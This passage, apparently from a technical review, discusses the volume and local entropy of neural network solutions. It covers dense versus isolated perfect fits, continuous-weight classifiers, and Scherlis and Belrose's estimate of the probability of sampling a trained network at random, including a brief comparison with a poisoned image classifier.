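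A region can be dense and still be atypical. Suppose there are 2^500 isolated perfect fits and one cluster containing 2^100 more. Anyone inside the cluster sees an enormous number of neighbours, but a uniform draw lands there with a probability of about 2^(−400). *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2023) describes the real case in the same way, with dense solutions exponentially numerous but greatly outnumbered. To make them visible in a calculation, as *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks* (2023) explains, one has to give more weight to solutions with many neighbours. In terms of the preference r, this means

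r(h) = N(h)^y

where N(h) is the number of perfect fits at a chosen distance from h. Setting y = 0 gives the uniform choice, and a larger y favours denser regions.

Stable algorithms are a broad class whose output changes only slightly when the training data changes slightly. Combining their theorem with earlier work, Gong and Li prove that, for this model with Gaussian inputs, every stable algorithm that succeeds with high probability finds an atypical perfect fit, so it does not choose uniformly. Intuitively, a small change in the data can destroy an isolated solution, and the nearest replacement is too far away for a stable algorithm to reach.

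Random labels contain no rule to learn, so the evidence on accuracy comes from tasks where a teacher classifier supplies the labels. For these tasks, the 2015 calculation by Baldassi and colleagues again finds that typical perfect fits are isolated, and it finds that those in dense regions have lower true error. In simulations, the algorithms' error was close to the prediction for the dense fits. A classifier with many perfect fits around it lies near their average, and averaging perfect fits reduces error in the teacher perceptron, which may be why the dense fits do better. High local entropy favours accuracy but is not necessary for it, since the teacher itself has no true error and is as isolated as a typical fit.

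They also trained a multilayer network with binary weights on MNIST until it made no training errors, and its test error was 1.25 per cent. From there they took a random walk through neighbouring networks that also made no training errors. The networks reached later in the walk were less accurate than the trained one.

### Local entropy with continuous weights

When a linear classifier has continuous weights, its perfect fits form a single convex region, and local entropy measures how deep inside the region a classifier lies. Uniform draws in high dimensions rarely land deep inside. In a 1,000-dimensional ball, for example, only 0.004 per cent of the volume lies within 99 per cent of the radius from the centre.

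In *Wide flat minima and optimal generalization in classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*, Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2020) calculated local entropy for two overlapping Gaussian clouds of equal size. They minimised a squared-error loss with an ℓ2 penalty of strength λ. With α = 0.7 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, raising λ lowered the true error towards 26.05 per cent, the lowest that any method can achieve from the training data. Raising λ also increased the local entropy, so the most accurate classifiers had the most other good classifiers around them.

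The result held in two versions of the calculation. In the first, neighbours only had to match the training error of the classifier at the centre. A stronger penalty raises that error, which makes the standard easier to meet and could have produced part of the result. The second version avoided this problem by using the same cutoff for every classifier.

The classifier that predicts best here makes some training errors. In the limit of large λ, the penalised solution points along the average of the input vectors, each multiplied by its label. At α = 0.7, that average mislabels about 6 per cent of the training examples, even though perfect fits exist. The calculation therefore links accuracy to wide regions of low, but not necessarily zero, training error.

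### The probability of drawing a trained network

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose estimated how likely weights drawn from the network's initialisation distribution would be to land near a particular trained network. They count weights as near if the output probabilities stay within 0.01 nats of the original, measured by relative entropy, all along the straight line from the trained network to those weights.

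The basic method resembles that of Huang and colleagues:

1. Choose a random direction and find the distance r at which the outputs have changed too much.
2. Raise r to the power W, the number of weights.
3. Average over many directions and multiply by a known constant.

For a Gaussian base measure, an integral of the density along each direction replaces the power of r.

The average is correct in principle, but in practice it comes out far too small. Because r is raised to a power in the millions, a few unusually long directions account for nearly all the volume, and random sampling almost always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sampled flat directions more often, using gradient statistics that the Adam optimiser already stores, and corrected for the uneven sampling. The chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^m is at most 10^(−m), so when two versions of the method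 disagree, the larger estimate is almost certainly closer to the truth.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million weights, the estimate is one in 10^(3.6×10⁸) (a 1 followed by 360 million zeros), or about 39 bits per weight. Computers usually store a weight in 32 bits or fewer, so either the estimate is still much too low or training has moved many weights far into the tails of the starting distribution. Pythia also does not fit its training text perfectly, so the figure describes how specific its behaviour is and is not direct evidence about typical perfect fits.

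A second experiment compared an ordinary and a poisoned image network, each with 3.4 million weights and trained on CIFAR-10. The poisoned network had the larger local volume for much of training. The order reversed after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to do much worse on new images. It had the smaller volume at the end of training, even when the estimate used only ordinary training images. Local volume tends to fall as any network learns, so a larger volume can also mean that a network has learned less.

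### One basin or all of them

The volume hypothesis concerns the combined volume of all accurate fits, whereas local volume describes only the surroundings of one network. Suppose an accurate basin has a million times the volume of each bad one, but there are a billion bad basins. Accurate fits then fill only 0.1 per cent of the space of perfect fits. Poisoning experiments measure the relative volume of the basins but not the number of bad ones. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* uses the same reasoning to suggest that training can favour a class of small basins if there are enough of them.

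Copies of the same function also add to the total. Reordering the units of a hidden layer leaves the outputs unchanged, so a layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! (about 10^2,568) equivalent arrangements. A local estimate counts only one of them. Density-of-states methods count every region at once, but so far they have been used only on small networks and datasets.

Scherlis and Belrose separate volume from the effect of training with an exact identity. For two sets of low-loss weights, A and B, the probabilities that training ends in each satisfy

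P(A)/P(B) = [Q(A)/Q(B)] × [f_A/f_B]

where Q is the starting distribution and f is the average factor by which training has raised or lowered the probability density in each set. If training sampled uniformly among fits with equal loss, the second ratio would be one. They consider that unlikely for real networks and propose a weaker hypothesis, in which the volume ratio matters more than the density ratio. To test it, they suggest estimating the share of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. This would give P(A) directly, and dividing it by Q(A) would show how strongly training favours that behaviour.
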